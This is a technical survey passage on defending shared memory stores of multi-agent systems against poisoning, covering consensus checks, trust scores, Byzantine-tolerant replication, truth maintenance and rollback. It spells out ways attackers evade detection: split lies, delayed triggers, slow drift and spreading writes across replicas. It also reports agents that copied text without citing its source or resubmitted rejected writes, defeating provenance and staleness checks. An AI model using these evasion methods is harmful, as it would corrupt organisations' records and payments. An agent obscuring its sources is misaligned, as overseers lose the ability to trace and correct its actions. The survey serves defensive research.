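All these results come from the system's own developers, and the test conditions favoured the guard. After each task, it received feedback from the benchmark's answer key on whether the team had been right. In a separate test on AppWorld with Gemma, removing that feedback lowered success from 88.4% to 67.7% and raised harm from 0.1% to 16.3%. Keeping the feedback but filtering only at retrieval gave 65.0% success and 21.6% harm, so both the feedback and the earlier checks mattered. In the common-sense test,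 the guard also started with some risk data derived from knowing which agents were attackers. The attackers generally didn't know about the guard. Two of the guard's eight signals detect multiple-choice answers and would be useless in a knowledge store for purchasing.

### Contradiction with other claims

A rule that each supplier has one payment account would flag Norvik's second account as soon as both claims were in the same replica. Similar rules catch honest misreadings too, such as one that produces a second head of finance. But they can also flag genuine corrections, because every correction contradicts the claim it replaces.

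Attackers can avoid contradictions by choosing a subject on which the store has no claims, or by presenting a lie as a later development, as the forged-update attack KEPo does. They can also split a lie across several records. "Norvik's invoices go through account holder 88" and "account holder 88 uses account B" may each look harmless and contradict nothing, but together they redirect the payment to account B. *MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) found that checks made when records are written to the store admit such records, which do harm only when an agent retrieves them together or when a trigger appears.

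Some systems keep checking memories after admitting them. *MemGuard* (2026) attaches to each memory a verifier's verdict, usage statistics and links to conflicting records, and later uses them to rank or retire it. Its purpose is to improve agents' work rather than stop attackers. It beat the strongest earlier method in all 16 of its developers' comparisons.

#### A-MemGuard

A-MemGuard, despite the similar name, is a different system. It looks for contradictions between the conclusions that memories lead to. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, describe the procedure:

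1. The agent retrieves K memories for a question, by default four.
2. For each memory mᵢ separately, the model explains how it bears on the question, and the system reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations, ρᵢ.
3. A function scores how far each chain diverges from the whole set: sᵢ = S(ρᵢ, {ρ₁, …, ρ_K}).
4. The agent discards every memory whose score exceeds a threshold τ. The system saves the rejected chain as a "lesson".
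5. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with past lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one.

Step 3 assumes that most retrieved memories are sound. In Wei and colleagues' analysis, chains from malicious and honest records shared less than 1% of their relations on average, which is why the method can work. However, a false approval limit uses the same relation as the true one, so comparing relations may not expose it.

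To test the system, the developers planted records directly in the memory of agents that answered general questions or worked with health records. The table gives the share of these attacks that succeeded from start to finish.

| Model and search method | Health records: without → with defence | General questions: without → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 36.0% → 23.3% |
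| Llama-3.1-8B, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 48.1% → 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 12.8% | 28.2% → 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REALM | 100% → 6.4% | 53.8% → 34.4% |

The paper's headline figure is a reduction of over 95% in attack success. Success fell by that much at the retrieval stage of the health-record tests, from 100% to at most 2.1%, but not in any of the start-to-finish results. Against an attacker who only asked questions, the success rate fell from about two thirds to about a quarter.

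Changes in accuracy on ordinary questions, which would fall if the system discarded good memories, ranged from a loss of 11.7 points to a gain of 14.1. Retrieving more memories strengthened the consensus. In one setting, raising the number retrieved (K) from two to eight cut the attack success rate from 42.1% to 4.3%, though the model must generate another explanation for each extra memory.

Outside tests have been less favourable. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, described earlier, the consistency check missed most false claims. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted the whole method to attacks on how agents turn experiences into memories. They counted only questions that the agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had answered correctly with clean memory.

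| What the attacker changes | Attack success without defence | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| The text written to memory | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| The evidence behind a memory | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| The contexts in which a lesson seems to apply | 70.4% | 66.1% |
| Which experiences the agent keeps | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| The order in which it processes them | 56.8% | 21.4% |

The average fell only from 58.8% to 50.6%, and the defence caused errors on 2.4% of the questions when memory was clean. It was still the best of the five defences tested. A keyword filter had no effect, since most of these attacks contain no suspicious words.

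A consensus check also fails when the consensus is wrong. If an attacker plants enough consistent entries to form the majority of those retrieved, the sound memories become the outliers. Honest agents can cause the same failure. In the earlier example, where three claims all came from one misread limit, a consensus check would probably discard the fourth agent's correct figure and save it as a lesson in what to avoid.

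### The writer's past behaviour

A store can stop trusting an agent whose claims keep turning out to be wrong, without judging each new claim. This also catches an honest agent with a persistent fault, such as misreading decimal points.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, presents a trust score of this kind. It treats an agent's reliability as an unknown probability and updates an estimate with each observation:

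trust = α / (α + β).

A new agent starts with a trust score of 0.67 (α = 2, β = 1). Good signs, such as consistent writes, increase α, and bad ones, such as contradictions or sudden bursts of writing, increase β. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete.

Bhardwaj simulated groups of ten agents that each performed 200 operations. In the test with a constant poisoner, honest agents ended with a trust score of 0.946 and the poisoner with 0.048. A "sleeper" that behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory claims fell from 0.902 to 0.249. No honest agent fell below the limit. However, these are the sole author's own results on synthetic data, and the honest agents never had to report a large, genuine change, so the lack of false positives is weak evidence that a real company would see none.

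The paper also publishes an update rule, with weights, that differs from the one in its simulation. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1, and the n-th signal changes that score by δ/(1 + 0.01n), where δ is −0.02 for a contradictory write. If trust can't exceed 1 and nothing offsets the losses, an agent can make about 42 contradictory writes before its score falls below 0.3. After 100 good operations it can make about 84, because later signals count for less.

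With those numbers, both kinds of error are possible. If a new handbook changes 50 policies, the finance agent could lose its right to write before it finishes entering them. An attacker who wants to redirect Norvik's payments needs only one contradictory write, which lowers a score of 1 to 0.98. A blocked attacker might also return under a new name with full trust, unless the store can verify identities.

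### Unusual vectors and frequent retrieval

A vector may have been planted if it lies near an empty centre or turns up in too many searches. As the previous section explained, filters based on these signs often miss vectors built from outside material. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists efficient anomaly detection in embedding spaces as an open problem.

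Honest claims can also look odd by these measures. The first claim about medical equipment in a store mostly about laptops has an embedding far from the others, and a notice about a port strike may suddenly appear in hundreds of searches. An ordinary false claim doesn't look odd. The false claim "Norvik uses account B" has almost the same wording as the true claim "Norvik uses account A", so their embeddings should be close, and agents will retrieve them about equally often.

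### Comparison with a trusted snapshot

The company could also save a copy of the store after someone has checked it, and later list everything in the current store that differs from that copy. This exposes unannounced edits to old claims, including changes by someone with direct access to the database who bypassed all the other checks. It works best for claims that should seldom change. If the approval limit differs from last month's copy and nobody has announced a new policy, someone should call to ask why.

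For prices and orders, almost every update on the list would be honest. A snapshot also protects any false claim that was already in the store when someone approved the snapshot. An attacker can also change a value so slowly that no comparison looks alarming.

Suppose an attacker raises the stored price of a Norvik laptop, initially 700 euros, by 4% a week, and the company flags any price that differs from the previous week's snapshot by more than 5%. The increases are never flagged, but after 26 weeks the price is 700 · 1.04²⁶, or about 1,940 euros. With the same 5% limit, a comparison with the original snapshot would flag the price in the second week. It would also flag prices that had risen legitimately over half a year, so the company needs both comparisons, with a higher limit for the longer one.

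### Why checks of single steps miss slow and delayed attacks

A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied memory poisoning attacks in 2,614 simulated trajectories, each a sequence of steps by an agent with memory. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* lists four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Drift and backdoor triggers could escape evaluations of individual steps because their effects appeared only in later interactions.

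In the fuller version of the article published by Stuff, the researcher adds that risk didn't always rise steadily. An agent could behave suspiciously at one stage, look normal at the next and carry out the attack later, so a clean result after an alarm doesn't prove that the alarm was false. The article supports following agents over time but gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how much this would improve detection.

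A delayed trigger is hard to catch for a different reason from drift. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that no single session contains evidence of both the planting and the use. Suppose an attacker stores the claim "invoices marked urgent already have approval" in March, and an urgent invoice arrives in May. Anyone checking in March would find what looks like an ordinary claim about office procedure, and the agent that acts on it in May would appear to be following a stored policy. *Hidden in Memory* studied this kind of attack on personal assistants, where a false memory planted through a document or web page can lie dormant and resurface in several later conversations.

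To connect a stored claim to a later action, a detector needs a record of which claims the agent read before it acted. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) uses the order of an agent's tool calls. Where agents look up addresses through a memory tool whose calls are visible to the detector, an attack can succeed only if the agent looks up memory before it sends an email. An honest agent might also look up an address before sending an email, so this pattern would work best where legitimate tasks rarely require that step.

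### What eventual consistency does to detection

All these checks depend on what a replica holds when it runs them. Suppose the connection between the offices is down when the company takes on a new supplier, Halden. The Lisbon agent reads the supplier's contract, and the Toronto agent reads a forged email.

| Time | Lisbon replica | Toronto replica | Where the contradiction is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
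| 09:00 | account C, from the contract | no account | nowhere |
| 09:10 | account C | account D, from the email | nowhere |
| 10:00 | account C | accounts C and D | Toronto |
| 10:01 | accounts C and D | accounts C and D | both |

As with the two heads of finance, the conflict appears only when replicas merge, so they have to check incoming updates as well as local writes. Even with both checks, an agent in Toronto can pay account D for 50 minutes before any replica has the evidence against it.

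Trust scores can also miss an attacker who spreads writes across replicas. Under SuperLocalMemory's published weights, a new attacker who sends 30 contradictory writes to each of five replicas keeps a score of about 0.47 at each one until the replicas exchange their observations. Sending all 150 writes to one replica would get the attacker blocked long before the last write.

The order of arrival also matters. Suppose an agent has made 60 contradictory writes and 100 good ones. A replica that receives the contradictory writes first blocks the agent after about 42 of them, while one that receives the good writes first ends up giving the agent a score of about 0.47 and keeps accepting its claims. In the α and β version, replicas would agree once they had the same signals if each signal adds a fixed amount, because sums don't depend on order.

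The order in which an agent processes genuine experiences can itself cause harm. When Pan, Shao and colleagues had agents process the same genuine experiences in random orders, the DeepSeek agent kept its proper behaviour in 77.5% of cases, compared with 42.1% in the order an attacker would choose. Checking the records individually would find nothing false. In a replicated store, an unlucky delivery order could have a milder version of this effect without any attacker.

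Comparing one replica with another's snapshot also causes false alarms, because some updates are still in transit. At ten writes a second and a delay of three seconds, about 30 claims differ at any moment for this reason. Waiting for the updates to arrive removes these alarms but delays detection.

Agents keep reading a false claim until it is corrected. If they read it 200 times an hour and the company detects it after 4.5 hours, 200 · 4.5 = 900 reads have returned it. If the correction takes another half hour to reach a replica that serves half of those reads, 50 more reads return the false claim, for a total of 950. Some of these agents will only have drafted something, but others may have paid an invoice or written new claims based on the false one.

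Holding every new claim for 4.5 hours would prevent those reads, but if one write in a thousand is malicious, it would also delay the 999 honest ones. That delay is usually tolerable for a change of payment account. But delaying a lower approval limit or a notice that a supplier has failed a credit check would let bad orders through.

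## How stores tolerate dishonest writers and undo false updates

A company that can't check every claim before agents read it will let some false ones into its store. It may also have to share the store with a partner it doesn't fully trust. It therefore needs replicas that converge even when one of them sends false information, and a way to remove a false claim along with anything agents have derived from it.

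### One label, two updates

The first section described a replica that sends Lisbon a limit of 5,000 and Toronto a limit of 50,000 under the same label. The offices may never notice the conflict, depending on how they compare the updates they have received. Many systems compare version vectors, which list the highest-numbered update received from each replica. Suppose the dishonest replica belongs to a contractor and this is its first update.

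| Replica | Update received as "contractor, number 1" | Version vector (Lisbon, Toronto, contractor) |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | the limit is 5,000 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Toronto | the limit is 50,000 | (0, 0, 1) |

The vectors match, so the offices exchange no updates and their copies remain different. Kleppmann (2022) points out in *Making CRDTs Byzantine Fault Tolerant* that signatures alone don't prevent this, because the contractor can sign both updates.

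Sending every update to both offices might not help either, because many CRDTs reject a new item if its identifier is already in use. Lisbon would then keep 5,000 and reject 50,000, while Toronto would do the opposite.

### How hash-linked histories restore convergence

The solution is to derive each update's identifier from its contents. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same string. If that string is the identifier, two different limits can't share one. Kleppmann and Howard (2020), in *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases*, built a replication method on this idea and proved that it works:

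1. A replica that writes an update includes the hashes of the latest updates it holds, called the predecessors. It signs the result and sends it out.
2. Each replica stores its updates as a graph in which every update points to its predecessors. The heads are the updates that no other update points to.
3. When two replicas connect, they exchange the hashes of their heads. If these match, the replicas hold the same updates, because each hash depends on the predecessors' hashes and therefore on the whole history behind them.
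4. If the heads differ, each replica requests the ones it lacks, then any missing predecessors, until the two histories meet.
5. Each replica discards updates with invalid signatures. Once no predecessor is missing, it applies the new updates, earlier ones first.

Suppose both offices hold update A, the old limit of 10,000. The contractor sends B (5,000) to Lisbon and C (50,000) to Toronto, each with A as its predecessor. Toronto then records an order, D, whose predecessor is C.

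| Step | Lisbon | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Before connecting | holds A and B | holds A, C and D |
| Exchange heads | sends the hash of B | sends the hash of D |
| Request missing heads | asks for D | asks for B |
| Reply | sends B | sends D |
| Check predecessors | D points to C, so asks for C | lacks nothing |
| Final reply | receives C | sends C |
| Afterwards | holds A, B, C and D | holds A, B, C and D |

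Both offices now have both limits, so a rule that allows only one limit can flag the conflict. The signatures also provide evidence against the contractor. An honest replica's new update always leads back to its own earlier ones, but B and C both carry the contractor's signature and neither leads back to the other. The contractor may have lied, restored an old backup or lost control of its key.

Replicas must also agree on which updates are valid. Under Kleppmann's rule, each one judges an update only by the history reachable through the update's predecessors, which is the same on every replica. If an update deletes a claim whose addition isn't in that history, every honest replica rejects the deletion, even if it holds the claim itself.

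#### What the guarantee covers

Kleppmann and Howard call the result Byzantine eventual consistency. It gives honest replicas strong eventual consistency, no matter how many other replicas are dishonest. The definition also requires:

- Atomicity: a replica applies all the changes in a transaction together.
- Authenticity: an update labelled as Lisbon's really came from Lisbon.
- Causal order: a replica applies an update only after the updates its author had already applied.
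- Invariant preservation: the state of an honest replica never breaks a declared rule.

The last requirement limits which operations the method can support. Kleppmann and Howard proved that the guarantee is possible if and only if the operations are invariant confluent, the same condition that Bailis and colleagues had found for honest replicas. The proof adapts the earlier argument about two offices that each appoint a head of finance. Even if both offices can reach other replicas, dishonest replicas can hide each office's appointment from the other until both appointments have taken effect.

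Honest replicas also need some connection that doesn't pass through dishonest ones. If the offices could communicate only through the contractor, it could withhold their messages.

The extra network traffic is small. In a prototype with four replicas, the basic method needed more round trips as updates accumulated. An improved version, which sends a compact summary of recent updates along with the heads, needed 1.03 round trips on average and added about one kilobyte of overhead per exchange. However, all the replicas in this test were honest, and a dishonest one could slow the others by flooding them with updates.

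Kleppmann's claim that hash identifiers and the validity rule are enough for most CRDTs is still a conjecture. Jacob, Bayreuther and Hartenstein (2021) showed that, for a narrower class of CRDTs, strong eventual consistency holds under any number of Byzantine faults, even if nobody detects the conflicting messages.

### What consensus adds

After the exchange, the offices agree that they have received two limits, but they have not agreed on which one to use. Byzantine consensus lets replicas choose one value, or one order for all updates, even though some of them may lie. The standard setting assumes that message delays can be unbounded at first but eventually become bounded. In that setting, tolerating f faulty replicas requires at least 3f + 1 replicas in total.

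Any two groups large enough to make a decision must have an honest member in common. If all the shared members were faulty, they could vote for 5,000 in one group and 50,000 in the other. With n replicas, of which f may be faulty, a decision can't wait for more than n − f votes, because the faulty replicas may never answer. Two groups of n − f voters share at least n − 2f members. To guarantee that one of these is honest, n − 2f must be at least f + 1, which gives n ≥ 3f + 1.

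| Replicas, one of them dishonest | Votes a decision can wait for | Smallest overlap between two groups | Can the groups choose different limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | yes, if the shared voter is the dishonest one |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | no, because one shared voter is honest |

Some algorithms need only 2f + 1 replicas, but they require signatures and a known limit on message delays.

| | Byzantine eventual consistency | Byzantine consensus, standard setting |
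|---|---|---|
| What honest replicas agree on | the set of updates | one value, or one order of updates |
| Dishonest replicas tolerated | any number | fewer than a third |
| During a partition | every replica can still write | only a side with enough voters can decide |
| Suitable for | adding claims, sources and retractions | choosing the approval limit or the head of finance |

A store can use consensus for some decisions and do without it for others. Kleppmann and Howard give the example of an auction that collects bids without consensus and uses consensus only to choose the winner. The purchasing company could likewise collect evidence about the approval limit without consensus and vote only on which limit applies. It would need four replicas to tolerate one dishonest replica, so two offices aren't enough. If the same administrator ran all four, one stolen password could compromise them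 all.

Neither method makes a signed claim true. Suppose the contractor signs the claim that Norvik uses account B. The signature shows whose key signed it, the hashes show that nobody has altered it since, and consensus could establish that the replicas accepted it and where it falls in the order of updates. All of this can be established without confirming the account with Norvik.

### False identities

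Consensus thresholds work only if each vote comes from a separate participant. In 2002, John Douceur described how one attacker can pose as many participants, which he called a Sybil attack. Suppose a company has four honest replicas and lets anyone add more. If an attacker adds two under different names, the attacker controls two of the six replicas, but a group of six can tolerate only one dishonest member.

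Kleppmann and Howard describe two established defences. A central authority can decide who may join, which suits a company that already knows its offices and partners. Open networks such as Bitcoin instead use proof of work, which ties voting power to computing effort and consumes enormous amounts of electricity.

Hash-linked histories need neither defence, because their guarantee doesn't depend on counting participants. But that guarantee covers only convergence, so ten false identities can still make a planted claim look as if ten agents support it. Kleppmann also notes that banning a participant doesn't repair the damage it has already done, so a company needs membership control even if its replicas would converge without it.

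### What a group key fails to prove

MELD authenticates updates with a key that all members share. The sender uses the key to compute a short code from the message, and the receiver checks the code by repeating the calculation. Lovén and colleagues explain that a matching code shows that the message came from someone with the key and that nobody without the key changed it on the way. The code doesn't identify which member sent the message, because any member could have produced it.

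MELD's messages also include their author's level of authority. Unless something ties each key to a level, a dishonest member can claim to be the EU authority and revoke a true claim. The other replicas would converge on "revoked", and that status is final.

The shared key also makes clean-up harder. If an attacker takes over one agent, the company can't use the codes to tell that agent's claims from the others', so it may have to review everything written since the break-in.

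Lovén and colleagues suggest giving each member its own key and using a directory that binds keys to authority levels, but they haven't tested either. Individual keys would let the company list every claim signed with a stolen key. A signature wouldn't show that the signer meant harm, since an honest agent deceived by a forged letter would sign the false claim with its own key.

### The order of a repair

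Suppose an attacker has planted an approval limit of 50,000 euros, when the correct limit is 5,000. Once someone discovers this, the company should proceed as follows:

1. Stop new reads. Replicas hide the claim from searches and pause orders that depend on it. This comes first because the later steps take time.
2. Retract the claim. An agent publishes a retraction that reaches every replica, and the company flags the forged document so that no agent reads it and writes the claim again.
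3. Find what agents derived from it, including summaries, checklists and saved procedures.
4. Correct the index. The store deletes the claim's vector and those of the claims that fall with it, and rebuilds any summaries and cached answers. Jointly trained vectors need retraining.
5. Notify agents and people who acted on the claim. An agent that read 50,000 this morning may still have it in its context, and someone has to review the orders that have already gone out.

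The third step is the hardest. Deleting every claim that ever depended on the false limit would remove some that are still justified.

### Truth maintenance

Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, solve this by recording the reasons for each belief. A justification is a set of premises that together support a conclusion, and a conclusion may have several justifications. The system accepts a conclusion as long as it accepts every premise in at least one of them. A graph of the claims below would have links from each premise to the conclusions it supports.

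| Claim | Justifications | After the false limit is retracted |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is 50,000 | forged document | retracted |
| Order 320 is for 8,000 | order form | stays |
| Order 321 is for 9,000 | order form | stays |
| The head of finance signed order 321 | signed form | stays |
| Order 320 can go out | the limit and the amount of order 320 | falls |
| Reserve 8,000 for order 320 | "Order 320 can go out" | falls |
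| Order 321 can go out | (1) the limit and the amount of order 321; (2) the signature | survives through (2) |

The system has to guard against circular support. Suppose the purchasing checklist cites the guide for new staff for the limit, and the guide cites the checklist. If the system kept every claim that had an accepted justification, the checklist and the guide would keep each other accepted after the original limit was retracted. To prevent this, the system can first suspend everything downstream of the retracted claim. It then restores each claim that has a justification whose premises are all accepted, and repeats this until nothing changes. The signature still justifies order 321, so the system restores it, but the checklist and the guide stay suspended because each can be restored only after the other.

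Doyle's system also allows a conclusion to depend on the absence of a claim. For example, "Norvik can receive orders" might hold unless the store contains a reason to block Norvik. If an attacker plants such a reason and the company later retracts it, the system accepts the conclusion again without anyone rewriting it.

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, from 1986, labels each conclusion with every minimal set of assumptions that supports it. "Order 321 can go out" would have two sets, one containing the limit and the amount, the other only the signature. When the company withdraws the limit, the system ignores every set that contains it and doesn't have to trace the graph again. It also records combinations of assumptions that can't all be true, such as limits of 5,000 and 50,000 for a policy that has only one limit. The labels let agents explore different assumptions in the same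 store, but the number of sets can grow exponentially, as the number of repairs does when a store has many conflicts.

Both systems rely on a complete record of justifications. A rule-based program can record its justifications automatically, but agents do not reliably report which claims they used.

### Rolling back an agent's memory

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, present a similar kind of repair for agents. (The same team built the Correlated Promotion Benchmark.) In MemTX, each record lists the records it came from. When an agent retracts a record, the system follows these links to everything derived from it, and the treatment depends on the type of record:

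- It revokes derived beliefs permanently.
- It quarantines summaries, profiles, index entries and shared copies until the system can rebuild them from the remaining sources.
- For a reversible action, it records that someone must undo it. It logs an irreversible action as "leaked".

This is stricter than truth maintenance. If one record says that order 321 can go out and lists both the limit and the signature as parents, retracting the limit revokes that record, even though the signature alone is enough to support it. An agent would then have to write the conclusion again. An attacker with permission to retract could also do a lot of damage by withdrawing a true limit that hundreds of claims depend on. Quarantining beliefs as well until someone confirms the retraction would probably be safer.

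Li and colleagues tested MemTX with five language models on 90 cases they had written, 60 with a trap and 30 without. In a separate test of 24 refund tasks, they counted how often an agent took an irreversible action based on a wrong value. They also tested their own reimplementation of Cordon, an earlier system that wraps agents' actions in transactions. The table shows the range across the five models.

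| Method | Required retractions carried out | Refund tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| MemTX | 96–100% | 0% |
| Cordon, with cascading retraction added | 96–100% | 17–25% |
| Cordon | 83% | 29–50% |

With cascading retraction added, Cordon matched MemTX at repair but not at preventing harm. MemTX also checks claims before agents can rely on them and blocks irreversible actions while claims await approval. Preventing harm therefore depends at least as much on checks and blocks before an action as on repair afterwards. On the 90 cases, MemTX completed the most tasks with four of the models. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, it completed 75.6%, about the same as the extended Cordon (77.8%).

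The researchers also checked 5.5 million possible states of the protocol and found none in which a claim stayed active after one of its sources was retracted. The check covered only recorded links in stores of up to four records. In a harder set of tests, agents copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine methods failed every case with every model. GPT-5.5 had copied the text without declaring its source, so the system had no link to follow.

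Retrieval logs like those Li and colleagues kept in their benchmark could supply missing links, but if an agent retrieves 20 claims for each conclusion and uses two, nine out of ten links are spurious. Such links justify rechecking a claim but not revoking it. The logs also omit anything another agent passed on in a message.

### When claims have crossed between agents

A false claim is harder to trace once agents have used it to write other records. The purchasing agent may have turned the limit of 50,000 into a step in a saved procedure, and a contractor's agent may have copied that procedure. Retracting the original claim doesn't change the procedure or its copy.

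*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an October survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on repairing such descendants. Most research deals with admitting, retrieving or blocking harmful information. The survey also found little on what happens after a repair, when agents resume learning and may reactivate what remains of the false information.

Chen and colleagues explain that recovery is harder to prove than an attack. One success shows that an attack works, but a repair has to cover every place from which the false information could still influence an agent. Suppose 20 claims came from the false limit and a repair has a 95% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

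Blocking one bad order therefore doesn't show that the company has fixed the cause. A better test would be to retract the limit, let all the agents keep working for several weeks, and then check whether any of them still use 50,000. The survey calls for long-running evaluations like this.

### How deleted claims come back

A replica that was offline during a repair still has the false claim. If the other replicas have kept the retraction, the returning replica receives it and hides the claim. If they have deleted the retraction to save space, the claim stays visible on the returning replica. In this example, the main replicas discard retractions after 30 days.

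| Date | Main replicas | Field laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | the limit of 50,000 is active | has the same claim and goes offline |
| 3 March | receive the retraction and hide the claim | claim still active |
| 2 April | delete both the claim and the retraction | claim still active |
| 10 April | receive the claim as if it were new | reconnects |

The merge works as designed, but the false limit is active again everywhere. Kleppmann and Howard's rule prevents this by letting replicas discard old history only after every replica has received a later update that builds on it. Each replica therefore needs a full list of members. A single lost laptop can delay the clean-up forever, and so could a dishonest replica that never confirms what it has received.

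The company could instead refuse to merge with any replica that has been away for more than 30 days. The laptop would have to load a fresh copy of the store and submit its unsent work as new claims, which would go through the usual admission checks. A replica restored from an old backup needs the same treatment, and shouldn't answer questions until it has caught up.

Agents can also bring back rejected claims by resubmitting them. In some of the MemTX tests, the system rejected an outdated write because a newer claim had arrived while the agent was working. The agent then resubmitted the write in a new transaction. The newer claim was already there when this transaction began, so the system no longer treated the write as late and compared the sources' authority instead. With three of the five models, this defeated the protection against outdated writes for every method tested.

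### Effects that cannot be undone

Restoring a store to an earlier state doesn't reverse side effects outside it. *VST* (2026), which describes a system of agents that look for investment signals, limits the term "exact rollback" to the system's own stores and doesn't claim to reverse other side effects.

| Action based on the false limit | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve money in the budget | release it | orders that the company turned down in the meantime |
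| Place an order | cancel it before it ships | a cancellation fee |
| Pay an invoice | ask for the money back | a loss, if the supplier refuses |
| Email a confidential price list | ask the recipient to delete it | the recipient's knowledge of the prices |

Whether an action is reversible may depend on when the company finds the error. MemTX gives each tool a fixed label, so it can't represent a refund that someone could stop this morning but not after it settles tomorrow. Its records of actions to undo are only instructions that a person or another program has to carry out.

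Blocking an action in time is more reliable than trying to reverse it, but the block has to cover every step leading to the action. In a scripted run of the harder MemTX tests, the system failed six of 56 cases. In four of those, an agent received a false tool result and took an irreversible action before submitting any claim for the system to check.
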